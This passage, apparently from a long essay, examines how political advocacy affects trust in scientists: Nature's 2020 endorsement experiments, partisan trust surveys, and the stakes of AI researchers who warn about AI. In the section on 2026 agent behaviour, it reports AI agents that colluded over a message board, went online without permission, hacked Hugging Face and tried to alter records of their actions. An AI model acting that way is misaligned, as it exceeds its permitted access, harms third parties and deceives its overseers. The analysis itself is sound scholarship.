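The first two falls among Trump supporters are larger than almost any effect in the experiments on policy advice. Before reading anything, Trump supporters thought *Nature* less well informed than Biden supporters did, by 0.39 standard deviations. The endorsement widened that gap to about 1.35.

The endorsement also affected what Trump supporters chose to read. While the Delta variant was spreading quickly, Zhang offered all participants easy-to-read articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants of the virus. They could choose articles from *Nature*, the Mayo Clinic (a well-known American hospital group), news websites or any combination. Among Trump supporters, 37.1 percent of those who had read about the redesign asked for the *Nature* article, compared with 22.9 percent of those who had read about the endorsement. They could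 still get the facts from the Mayo Clinic, so this doesn't show that they ended up knowing less about vaccines.

The endorsement did not detectably change participants' opinions of the candidates, even on the pandemic and the use of science, which were its main subjects. The estimates ruled out a gain for Biden of more than about 0.12 standard deviations. But the experiment took place nine months after the election and left out people who preferred neither candidate. Undecided voters in October 2020 might have been easier to persuade.

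Zhang also asked people beforehand whether they thought *Nature* had endorsed a candidate. Among Trump supporters, trust fell two to three times as much in those who thought an endorsement very unlikely as in those who were sure of one. This suggests that they thought less of the journal because of what they had learned about it, not just because politics had put them in a bad mood. Later endorsements may also do less new damage, because they surprise fewer people.

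### Objections and later tests

According to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, both reviewers were enthusiastic, but one thought Zhang had claimed too much. The reviewer said the experiment showed that an endorsement can reduce trust, but not that this one did so in 2020 or that others will. The reviewer also pointed out that the effect might not last. Zhang agreed and deleted his suggestion that it was probably long-lived.

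In *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024) reanalysed Zhang's data but did not recruit new participants, so their study is only a limited replication. They reproduced nearly all his results and confirmed the harm to *Nature*, but found weaker evidence that trust in scientists in general had fallen.

Syropoulos and colleagues (2026) ran three preregistered experiments with 6,281 participants for *Presidential candidate endorsements by scientific journals decrease trust in science*. As Pielke describes the design in *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions*, some participants read a neutral description of a journal, and others read the same description with excerpts from its editorial on the 2020 or 2024 election. Those who saw the excerpts trusted science less as an institution and were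 more inclined to think that scientists' values shape their findings. Both moderates and conservatives lost trust, while liberals' trust hardly changed.

P4, the premise that a loss of trust spreads to the field, therefore has some support here. In Zhang's data, the fall in trust in scientists was between a sixth and a quarter as large as the fall in trust in *Nature*. Trust in scientists might fall even less if the journal were one that few people regard as representing science.

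### Did *Nature* lose trust by taking a side?

P2 and P3 together imply that advocates lose credibility because they no longer seem impartial. Hicks, a philosopher of science who helped repeat the experiment on scientists' stated values and the chemical BPA, doubts that this explains Zhang's result. In *The Nature endorsement and the value-free ideal* (2023), he points out that Biden supporters also saw the journal take a side but trusted it no less.

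People may demand neutrality only from those who disagree with them. Hicks replies that readers in the BPA experiment did not prefer a scientist who shared their values, but this is weak evidence about elections, because few people are divided over BPA and nobody in that experiment criticised a president the readers had voted for. Hicks thinks Trump supporters saw the editorial as scientists trying to blame Trump for health agencies' failures and gain power for themselves. This is a guess, since Zhang did not ask them about it.

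Zhang takes a simpler explanation from economics, that people judge a source by whether it agrees with what they already believe. Someone who thinks Trump handled the pandemic well will conclude that a journal calling his response disastrous doesn't know what it is talking about. This would explain why Trump supporters' confidence that *Nature* was well informed fell more than their confidence that it was unbiased, which was lower to begin with. If this is right, much of the damage came from Trump supporters thinking the journal was wrong, and a journal that criticised Trump without endorsing Biden might have lost nearly as much trust, which Zhang suggested testing.

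### *Nature*'s defence

*Nature*'s editors replied in March 2023 that they would still endorse candidates when the occasion demanded it. They argued that "when candidates threaten a retreat from reason, science must speak out" (quoted in Ball, *Should science be free from politics*) and that "inaction has costs, too" (quoted in Bailey, 2023, *Virtue Signaling by Scientific Journals Backfires, New Study Finds*). They endorsed Kamala Harris in 2024.

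Staying silent may well do harm, but an endorsement reduces that harm only if it changes something, and Zhang found no sign that the endorsement changed minds. The editors could answer that they wanted to put their judgement on record, as Szilard did with his petition in 1945. That is a respectable reason, but it is less convincing to a virologist in a conservative state who has to persuade patients to trust her, because the endorsement makes that harder and she had no say in it.

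Zhang writes in *Scientific Organizations Making Political Endorsements Can Undermine Public Trust in Scientific Expertise* that scientists can often recommend policies without losing credibility, but that endorsing a candidate "may be one step too far". Hyde argues in *Science Shouldn't Be Political* that scientific institutions should stay out of politics except in rare cases.

Pielke thinks individuals should be free to take political positions but institutions should not, because they are supposed to serve everyone. He recalls asking Frank Press, who led the US National Academy of Sciences in the 1980s, why it never studied President Reagan's plan for a missile defence system. Press said that about 60 percent of the academy's members had signed a petition against the plan, so nobody would have believed a report was independent.

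The story illustrates a harm that opinion polls don't measure, the loss of advice an institution could otherwise have given. But it is one man's recollection some twenty years later, and it also weakens Pielke's distinction, because the members had signed as individuals. The petition did not prevent all independent advice, since the American Physical Society published an influential study of the proposed laser and particle-beam weapons in 1987.

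### Scientists who show their politics on Twitter

Far more scientists express political views online than through journal editorials. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) used language models to classify Twitter posts by 97,737 American academics from 2016 to 2022. Forty-four percent took a side at least once on abortion, climate action, immigration, income redistribution or racial equality, compared with 7 percent of ordinary American users. But taking a side once in seven years was enough to be counted, and only about 5 percent of the academics' posts mentioned any of these subjects.

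The researchers then asked 1,704 Americans to rate the credibility of five invented scientists from 0 to 10. Each scientist's gender, field, seniority and university varied at random. A Twitter biography and a real tweet showed whether the scientist was neutral or leaned moderately or strongly towards one party. The table compares each partisan scientist's credibility with that of the neutral one.

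| Scientist | All readers | Democratic readers | Republican readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Democrat | −11% | about the same | −26% |
| Moderate Democrat | −7% | about the same | −16% |
| Moderate Republican | −9% | −18% | +3% |
| Strong Republican | −39% | −60% | −12% |

Readers were also 42 percent less willing to read an opinion piece by the strong Republican scientist and about 11 percent less willing to read one by the strong Democrat. A second sample of 2,000 people gave much the same results.

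The neutral scientist was the most credible on average, as Alabrese and colleagues emphasise, but most partisan scientists lost little credibility among readers on their own side. Democrats rated Democratic scientists about as highly as neutral ones, and Republicans slightly preferred a moderate Republican to a neutral scientist. Only the strong Republican clearly lost credibility with both groups. P3 therefore seems to hold mainly for an audience that disagrees with the scientist, much as Pielke said of "combatant academics".

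The strong Republican may have done worst partly because the scientists' tweets differed in subject as well as politics, and the Republican's were about medicine. But 135 journalists who saw only the biographies still rated a strong Republican 33 percent less credible than a neutral scientist. They rated a strong Democrat 5 percent less credible, a difference that could be due to chance. Many of the journalists were liberal, so the Republican's lower rating probably reflects their politics more than any general dislike of Republican scientists.

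In a further test, economists shared research on a politically charged subject. Republicans found an economist less credible when the research did not fit their politics, even if the economist had not stated a party loyalty. Scientists who never endorse a candidate can still lose credibility this way, because they can hardly avoid every finding that one party dislikes.

### Confidence by party since the 1970s

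Republicans did not always trust science less. The sociologist Gordon Gauchat, whom Zhang cites on the long decline, analysed American surveys from 1974 to 2010. Conservatives began the period with more trust in science than liberals or moderates and ended it with the least. Gallup and the Pew Research Center have published figures by party:

| Survey | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 1975 | 72% | 67% |
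| Gallup, 2021 | 45% | 79% |
| Pew, April 2020 | 85% | 91% |
| Pew, October 2023 | 61% | 86% |
| Pew, October 2024 | 66% | 88% |

Gallup counted people with "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence in science, while Pew counted those with at least "a fair amount" of confidence in scientists. Pew's figures are higher mainly because its standard is easier to meet, so only changes within each series are informative. In Gallup's series, confidence fell among Republicans, but a rise among Democrats kept the total from falling far. In Pew's series, confidence fell in both parties after April 2020, but about five times as much among Republicans.

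*Nature*'s endorsement can explain very little of this divide. Most of the change in Gauchat's data happened before 2010. In Zhang's experiment, Trump supporters who had *not* read about the endorsement rated scientists' impartiality 0.94 standard deviations lower than Biden supporters did, and reading about it added only about 0.18 to that gap. If one Trump supporter in ten heard about the endorsement in 2020 and reacted like those in the experiment, Trump supporters' average trust in scientists' impartiality would have fallen by less than 0.02 standard deviations, too little for an ordinary poll to detect. Many endorsements, marches and partisan posts over several years could have a larger combined effect, but nobody has measured it.

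### Three explanations for the divide

One explanation for the divide is that conservatives lost trust in scientists because scientists became involved in politics. The experiments show that this can happen, and conservatives' opinion of scientists also fell after the 2017 March for Science. But the timing fits less well. In 1964 a national organisation of scientists and engineers campaigned for Lyndon Johnson against the Republican Barry Goldwater, yet in 1975 Republicans had slightly more confidence in science than Democrats did. Conservatives' trust also fell for decades before academics began arguing on Twitter.

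Another explanation is that party leaders turned against scientists and their voters followed. This fits the pandemic better. In April 2020 supporters of both parties had great confidence in scientists, and afterwards both saw the same reversals over masks and the same dispute about lockdowns, so scientists' errors alone can't explain why Republicans lost so much more trust. Republican leaders' attacks on health officials could explain the difference, although Republican voters may have disliked the restrictions anyway, and their leaders may just have repeated what they already thought.

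The third explanation is that regulation led the party closer to business to see some research as a threat. From 1970, the US government created agencies that used research on pollution, workplace hazards and unsafe consumer products to restrict companies. If this explanation is right, conservatives should distrust scientists who study the harm products do, but not those who develop new products. In 2013, Aaron McCright and colleagues found that conservatives did trust the first group less than liberals did, and trusted the second group more. The divide also varies by field today. Americans' views of AI scientists are more negative but less political than their views of climate scientists, according to *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*.

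Regulation seems to best explain the early decline in trust and which fields it affected most. It can't be the full explanation, because most Republican voters don't own heavily regulated businesses such as chemical companies, and had to learn from somebody that environmental science threatened them. They most likely learned this from politicians and broadcasters, so the second and third explanations complement each other more than they conflict. Scientists' own political activity probably deepened a divide that already existed and gave those politicians and broadcasters material to quote.

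All three explanations treat distrust as a matter of party or ideology, which may be too simple. The University of Florida's *Support for scientific funding doesn’t have to be partisan* (2026) describes research in which resentment of scientific "elites" explained distrust of American science agencies better than ideology did.

### Other countries

Britain has a milder version of the American divide. In a survey of more than 4,000 people, 84 percent had at least some trust in science, but 29 percent thought social and political causes influenced it too much (Times Higher Education, *Science too driven by political causes, third of UK voters fear*, 2026). *Trust in scientific institutions and experts during the first 2 years* (Jallinoja, Vento and Väliverronen, 2024) found that trust in science stayed high in Finland from 2020 to 2022, but supporters of the right-wing Finns Party were less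 likely than other voters to trust the national health institute.

Germans seem more supportive of basing political decisions on science than of scientists taking part in politics. *An anchor in troubled times* reports that the share who thought political decisions should rest on science rose from 56 percent in September 2019, when the question concerned climate change, to 81 percent in April 2020, when it concerned COVID-19. Yet over the same period, more people agreed that scientists should not get involved in politics.

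The 68-country survey by Cologna and colleagues gives the best reason not to generalise from America. People on the right trusted scientists less in several Western countries, but in many countries political orientation made no clear difference, and in a few, people on the left trusted them less. Conservative views alone therefore can't explain why American Republicans lost confidence in scientists.

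## AI researchers who warn about AI

Unlike the climate scientists, epidemiologists and journal editors in the earlier disputes, many of the people who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) sell the thing they warn about. Some run the companies that build it, and others work for those companies and own shares in them. According to P2, credibility depends on seeming impartial. A financial stake is a more obvious reason to doubt someone's impartiality than a policy recommendation is.

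### The warnings of 2023 and 2024

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Signers included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, and Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company that July. No major laboratory stopped. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, still thinks a pause would have been premature. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compares studying the safety of those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

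A one-sentence statement followed in May 2023. Its signers wanted the world to prioritize preventing human extinction from AI, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). The statement named no policy, so leading academics and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could all sign it.

Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of the field, had left Google a few weeks earlier. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company. He also gave his age, 75, as a reason, so he probably gave up less by leaving than a younger researcher would have.

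In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, six of them anonymously. They asked AI companies to let former staff criticise them over risks, and not to punish staff who went public after internal complaints had failed. Unlike the signers of other warnings about AI, they were mainly asking for permission to speak.

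### The warnings since October 2025

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost all mental tasks. The ban would last until the public strongly supported building superintelligence and scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. The signers included Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, but not the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

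Amodei distanced himself from the most alarmed campaigners in a January 2026 essay. He complained that the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 had often sounded like religion or science fiction, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, but he also thought the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026" than in 2023.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had broken out of a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face. A week later about 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, stresses that the signatories wanted to prepare for a slowdown, not to start one.

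The letter had support from management as well as employees. The signers included Amodei, four other founders of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Both companies welcomed the letter, while Meta declined to comment, Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

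On 12 September Amodei went further and wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a group of agents could misbehave. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside every leading company, then agreeing on limits among companies in democracies, and finally seeking agreements with governments such as China's. Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators at once. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's company endorsed the essay within two days, but President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*

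*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gave a more technical warning on 28 September. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz. In the scenario they examine, AI systems take over AI research, and each better system speeds up the development of the next. Years of progress might then take only months.

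Discoveries also get harder to make as a field matures. Whether this stops the acceleration depends on the returns to research effort, which Chan and colleagues call *r*. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed research, progress would be ten times faster than today about a year and a half after full automation.

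Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is weak. The estimates of *r* rely on limited data, and the evidence is mixed on whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop the acceleration. They have no direct evidence on how much it would be slowed by long training runs, which can take three months or more. Even so, they want governments to prepare urgently, because there may be no time to do so once the acceleration begins.

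### Who the warners are and which roles they play

| Speakers | Examples | What they could gain or lose | Role in Pielke's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | Hinton, Bengio | Standing, and funding for research on AI safety | Open issue advocates |
| Company leaders | Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI | The value of their companies, and influence over future rules | Open issue advocates |
| Employees | Signers of *Pacing the Frontier* | Salaries, shares and their employer's goodwill | Issue advocates who ask for more options |
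| People who resigned | Daniel Kokotajlo, Jacob Coxon | Lost shares, but freedom to speak and publicity | Open issue advocates |

Chan and colleagues come closest to being honest brokers. They list many measures for governments to consider, from compulsory reporting to ways of pausing particular research. They also warn that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except one it favours. But they give far less space to the case for leaving the companies alone, so on the main question of whether governments should intervene, they are issue advocates too.

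The employees asked only for more options, which brought together people who disagreed. The Decoder reports that one signer, Danny Sawyer of Google, thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

Some people speak in several roles. Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz signed the September paper in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). That is hard to keep in mind when the first sentence of Olson's *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (2026) names their employers. To judge Dawn Song's stake, readers need to know both of her affiliations. The paper's author list places her at the University of California, Berkeley, while the employees' letter lists her as a vice-president at Meta, according to The Decoder.

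### Do warnings advertise the product?

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander described and rejected three versions of the charge that AI companies warn about AI out of self-interest. He is not neutral, since he wrote a well-known scenario about dangerous AI with Kokotajlo, one of the people who resigned.

One criticism of AI researchers' warnings is that they are advertising. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. Quartz more mildly described Amodei's January essay as partly a positioning statement. The charge holds only if danger makes the product look powerful, the warnings attract more customers and investors than they put off, and this gain is the reason for the warnings.

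The first premise is plausible because a program that can break into computers can probably also write good software. The second is a guess. Amodei was telling possible investors that his company should improve its product more slowly, which companies rarely say in advertisements.

Alexander's best evidence counters the third premise. He notes that Amodei debated the risks of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In a 2017 podcast, when he was an ordinary OpenAI employee, Amodei said he hoped companies could be persuaded to cooperate on safety. Hinton no longer works for an AI company, yet he puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity between 10 and 50 percent.

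This history makes it very unlikely that Amodei invented the danger to sell Claude, Anthropic's AI model. But a sincere belief can also help someone's business, and that business interest may influence how he acts on the belief. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei means what he says but puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern, since he is "not worried enough to delay going public".

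### Would the rules burden rivals?

The charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry controls the rules meant to control it, is harder to answer. The charge holds only if the proposed rules would hurt competitors more than the companies that want them. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that only rich, established companies could afford to comply, and that the real target may be models that anyone can download and run. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit.

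If compliance cost every company $20 million a year, a company with sales of $50 billion would spend 0.04% of its revenue on it, while one with sales of $40 million would spend half. Chan and colleagues would therefore apply the strictest reporting and auditing to companies whose systems are at the frontier or above some capability threshold. This protects small companies, though one that was about to catch up would bear the full cost just as it became a serious rival.

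Unlike fixed costs, limits on the pace of progress restrict the leaders most and give followers time to catch up. The American Conservative replies that the leaders would save money, because they could spend less on training without fear that a rival would overtake them. It says these companies are not exactly profitable. That motive seems to fit OpenAI better than Anthropic, which Karpf says has had two consecutive profitable quarters.

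Karpf objects that Amodei's plan would have the government require the testing and auditing Anthropic already does. Karpf also expects embedded evaluators to lose their independence, because if they earn a fifth as much as the staff around them, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company. According to The American Conservative, Anthropic has since hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Banks also have embedded supervisors, but they work for the government, and a bank can't dismiss them.

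Bengio and Hinton also want governments to constrain AI, and neither runs a company that would gain from weaker competition. Their support makes it unlikely that the companies invented the case for regulation. It doesn't show whether a particular rule is fair, which depends on who has to obey it and who enforces it. A listener can reasonably believe Amodei about the danger and still want someone else to write the law.

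### Do they distract from present harms?

Another complaint is that talk of extinction takes attention away from harm AI already does. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that work on AI safety has favoured speculative, long-term risks over immediate ones that affect some groups more than others. They want researchers and policymakers to address risks the public already worries about. They don't accuse anyone of causing the distraction deliberately. Alexander attributes to unnamed cynics the stronger claim that companies talk about extinction to keep plagiarism and water use out of the news.

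Both versions assume that concern about one danger reduces concern about another. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this assumption in experiments published in 2025, with more than 10,000 participants. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but did not make them less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Legislators and journalists have less time than survey participants, though, so the warnings could still displace other subjects from their agendas.

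The warnings also cover some of these harms. Olson notes that Hinton has talked about job losses, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and Chan and colleagues discuss disruption to jobs. But neither Amodei nor Chan and colleagues say much about bias, privacy or copyright. Auditors who look for signs that a system has escaped control will not necessarily notice that it discriminates against job applicants.

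### Stakes that point the other way

Some people have risked or given up money to warn about AI. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Alexander says this refusal could have cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI later dropped such agreements. Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and probably gave up millions. He said that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Trent reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the risk above 10 percent within ten years.

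These statements go against the speakers' own interests, so they are hard to explain as marketing. They are good evidence of sincerity but weaker evidence that the danger is real, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. Someone who resigns may also gain an audience or donations for a new organisation. Hubinger shares much of Coxon's fear and has stayed, so a researcher's decision to keep a well-paid job doesn't show that the fear is unfounded.

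Companies have accepted costs too. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. In September, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. These decisions are a bigger sacrifice than signing a letter, but they don't require a belief that AI could cause extinction. A company whose product might attack other people's computers has ordinary legal and commercial reasons to delay it.

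The companies' stock-market plans are ambiguous evidence of their motives. *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, in Outlook India, reports that Anthropic has confidentially filed a draft of the document it needs to sell shares to the public. Observers expect the listing to value the company at more than $2 trillion, according to The New Indian Express. Pacing AI development could lower that value by slowing growth or raise it by protecting Anthropic's lead. American law also requires companies that sell shares to disclose serious risks, so some frankness is prudent. OpenAI has postponed its own listing until next year, citing safety, though The American Conservative suspects that its growing losses contributed to the decision.

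Sceptics have financial stakes too. Alexander points out that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. If a commercial interest disqualifies Amodei's warning, it should also disqualify LeCun's reassurance.

### What the agents did in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence that the warnings had some substance. About 1,200 agents were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents instead coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of what they had done. Researchers had long warned that capable systems might pursue a goal in ways nobody intended, and an AI company has now had to report such a case in its own systems.

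The attack doesn't show that the more extreme warnings are right. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse requests for the test, and that the models seemed intent on finding its answers. Amodei acknowledges that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto mentions negligence across the industry as another explanation for such incidents. Both explanations can be true, because an agent can misbehave in a badly built test, but negligence is a reason for better security rather than slower progress.

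Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet by infecting huge numbers of computers. His forecast is based on one summer's events, but it has a date, so people can check by September 2027 whether any system has become capable of this. Like a climate warning, it could also turn out wrong because companies acted on it.

### Do the warners speak for their field?

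In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London emailed nearly 100,000 people who had published AI papers and analysed replies from 4,260 of them, or about 4 percent. The response rate they report, 7.6 percent, includes everyone who started the questionnaire.

O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI, and 3,718 answered. Only 3.4 percent named existential risk, while 10.6 percent named malicious use, 9.9 percent misuse, 8.8 percent misinformation and 7.1 percent jobs. They conclude that a few powerful voices dominate the debate, while most researchers have more ordinary concerns.

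The 3.4 percent figure somewhat understates worry about powerful AI. Another 4 percent named alignment and control (whether AI systems will do what people want), 2 percent named advanced AI, and 1 percent named human disempowerment. Together these make up at most about 10 percent, since one answer could fall into several categories. That is about as many as named malicious use, but still a small minority. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that existential risk was named about equally often in universities and industry. One might expect it to be named more often in industry if the fear were mainly a sales pitch.

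Other surveys seem to have produced different results. The research group AI Impacts questioned 1,580 conference authors in 2024, and Field questioned 111 experts for his 2025 study. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked 475 people about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks.

| Survey | Question | Answer |
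|---|---|---|
| O'Donovan and colleagues | What one thing most worries you? | 3.4% name existential risk |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | How likely is extinction or similarly severe disempowerment? | More than half say at least 10% |
| Field | Should technical researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77% agree |
| Field | Are catastrophic risks generally overstated? | 43% agree |
| AAAI | Will scaling up current methods produce AGI? | 76% say unlikely or very unlikely |

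Someone who thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of ending humanity would presumably name that as their greatest worry. The gap between the surveys' results probably comes partly from their questions. Someone asked for the probability of extinction may give a round figure without having thought about it before, while someone answering an open-ended question will write whatever comes to mind. O'Donovan and colleagues also criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as able to predict such things, and note that the group focuses on existential risk. Both surveys could miss many researchers who don't answer emails about AI's dangers.

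Field found that experts fall roughly into two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees future AI as an agent they might not be able to control. The least worried experts knew the least about safety research. He takes this to mean that the field needs clearer explanations of the basic concepts, but the lack of worry may explain the lack of knowledge, since people who think a danger is imaginary have little reason to study it. His sample also included fellows of a safety programme.

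The University College London survey shows more support for the warners on the speed of development. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* reports that four in ten respondents disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29 percent agreed. But 54 percent saw more benefits than risks, and only 9 percent saw more risks than benefits. All these surveys were done before the attack on Hugging Face, and most before AI systems could do much research, so opinion may have shifted since.

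LeCun is the most prominent dissenter. According to Field, he puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero, and HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI" sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie" periculoasă* notes that he took no part in the September paper. He has long argued that today's language models are not a path to human-level intelligence, and that nobody can sensibly design safeguards for a kind of machine that doesn't yet exist. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, as earlier technologies did, giving society time to adapt. Automated AI research challenges both arguments, but although it has shown that progress can speed up, it has not so far shown that people will lose control.

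AI researchers who warn about AI represent the views of a sizeable part of their field when they say catastrophic risk should be taken seriously, but not when they present extinction as the field's main concern.

### Compared with 1945 and climate science

Alberto likens the dispute between worried companies and unworried governments to Oppenheimer's meeting with Truman. The comparison is a good one politically, because the atomic scientists needed Stalin's agreement and any global limit on AI needs China's. Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. As in 1945, expertise in the technology gives the people warning about it no power over another country's government, which limits P1.

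Checking compliance with an AI agreement would be harder than it was for nuclear weapons. The New Indian Express points out that the 1963 test-ban treaty covered only tests that other countries could detect, and that satellites could count missiles. From outside, a data centre training a new AI model looks the same as one answering users' questions.

AI researchers disagree more about the hazard itself than the atomic scientists did. By the time the atomic scientists campaigned in public, nobody doubted that the bomb worked, and the scientists disagreed mostly about what to do. Field cites one AI researcher who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99 percent, while LeCun puts it near zero. Climate scientists argue about how much the world will warm, but nearly all of them agree that people are warming it. A listener who trusts experts in general can rely on that agreement without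 understanding climate models, but has no comparable agreement to use in choosing between Hinton and LeCun.

Tobacco companies cast doubt on the dangers of their product, so the public could be more suspicious of their reassurances than of warnings from outsiders. AI companies, by contrast, say the product they sell may be dangerous, which makes it harder to tell what their interest is. People who see these warnings as hype may also dismiss those of independent academics such as Hinton and Bengio, as P4 predicts.

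It is more useful to ask what evidence would change the speaker's mind, as one would ask of a tobacco company's doubts. Chan and colleagues do say what would count against their warning. The acceleration they fear from better software would not happen if *r* turned out to be below 1, or if experiments needed proportionally more computing power as models grew. But much of the data needed to find out belongs to the companies. Outsiders can check the temperature record, but they have to take Anthropic's word that its AI systems now do 26 percent of its research and development with only high-level supervision.

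## How the public judges experts with a stake in the warning

Most people can't check a claim about what happens inside an AI company, so they judge it partly by who makes it and what stake that person has. A stake is any money, status or power the speaker would gain or lose if the audience believed the warning. Psychologists have studied how listeners take stakes into account since the 1960s, though mostly with speakers such as politicians, criminals and friends of people selling cars.

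### Knowledge bias and reporting bias

Wood (1978), in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, distinguishes two reasons for doubting a speaker. Listeners who suspect knowledge bias think the speaker has seen only one side of the issue, while those who suspect reporting bias think the speaker knows the truth but won't say it. An AI safety researcher whose friends all fear AI may arouse the first suspicion, and a company spokesman protecting a share price may arouse the second.

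Listeners discount a claim that serves the speaker's interests, because those interests could explain why he made it even if it were false. When he makes a statement against interest, meaning a claim that harms his own interests, they tend to infer that the facts were strong enough to overcome his stake.

In the classic demonstration, from 1966, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams attributed arguments about the criminal justice system to either a criminal or a public official. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone that the courts should have less power. But Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* recounts that he was very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement, doing about as well as the official.

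In 1978 Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken tested both suspicions with a story about a small town whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal drastically and risk financial trouble, or change it gradually and risk ruining the river permanently. Participants read a campaign speech in which a lawyer running for mayor took the environmental side. Some learned that he had past ties to environmental groups, and others that he had them to industry. The experimenters also varied his audience, which was either company workers or a group of environmentalists and tourism businessmen.

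Readers thought the lawyer with environmental ties was sincere but biased, and that a candidate who told environmentalists what they wanted to hear was insincere. Both were less persuasive than a candidate whom readers hadn't expected to give the speech. Leaders of AI companies are usually defended on the grounds that they worried about AI long before they could profit from it. That defence addresses only the suspicion of reporting bias, meaning that they don't say what they really believe. They may have worried sincerely for fifteen years and still have seen only one side.

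The penalty for having a stake may be smaller than these results suggest. Wood cites an experiment in which a speaker who said what people expected lost a little credibility but persuaded them as much as a speaker they had no expectations about. Much of the gap may therefore come from the extra weight people give to statements against interest. Wood also expected that extra weight to disappear when a claim is very far from what the listener already believes, as a warning of human extinction is for many people.

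### Whose interest the speaker goes against

In *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation* (Petty, Fleming and colleagues, 2001), 66 white students read the opening of a letter about who should get a university scholarship. The writer, who was Black, recommended either himself or another finalist in some versions, and either minority students or the children of alumni in others. Readers trusted him more when he recommended the other finalist over himself. When he argued against his group's interest, they were surprised but trusted him no more, perhaps because some thought him disloyal. In a second experiment, this surprise led people to examine the arguments more closely.

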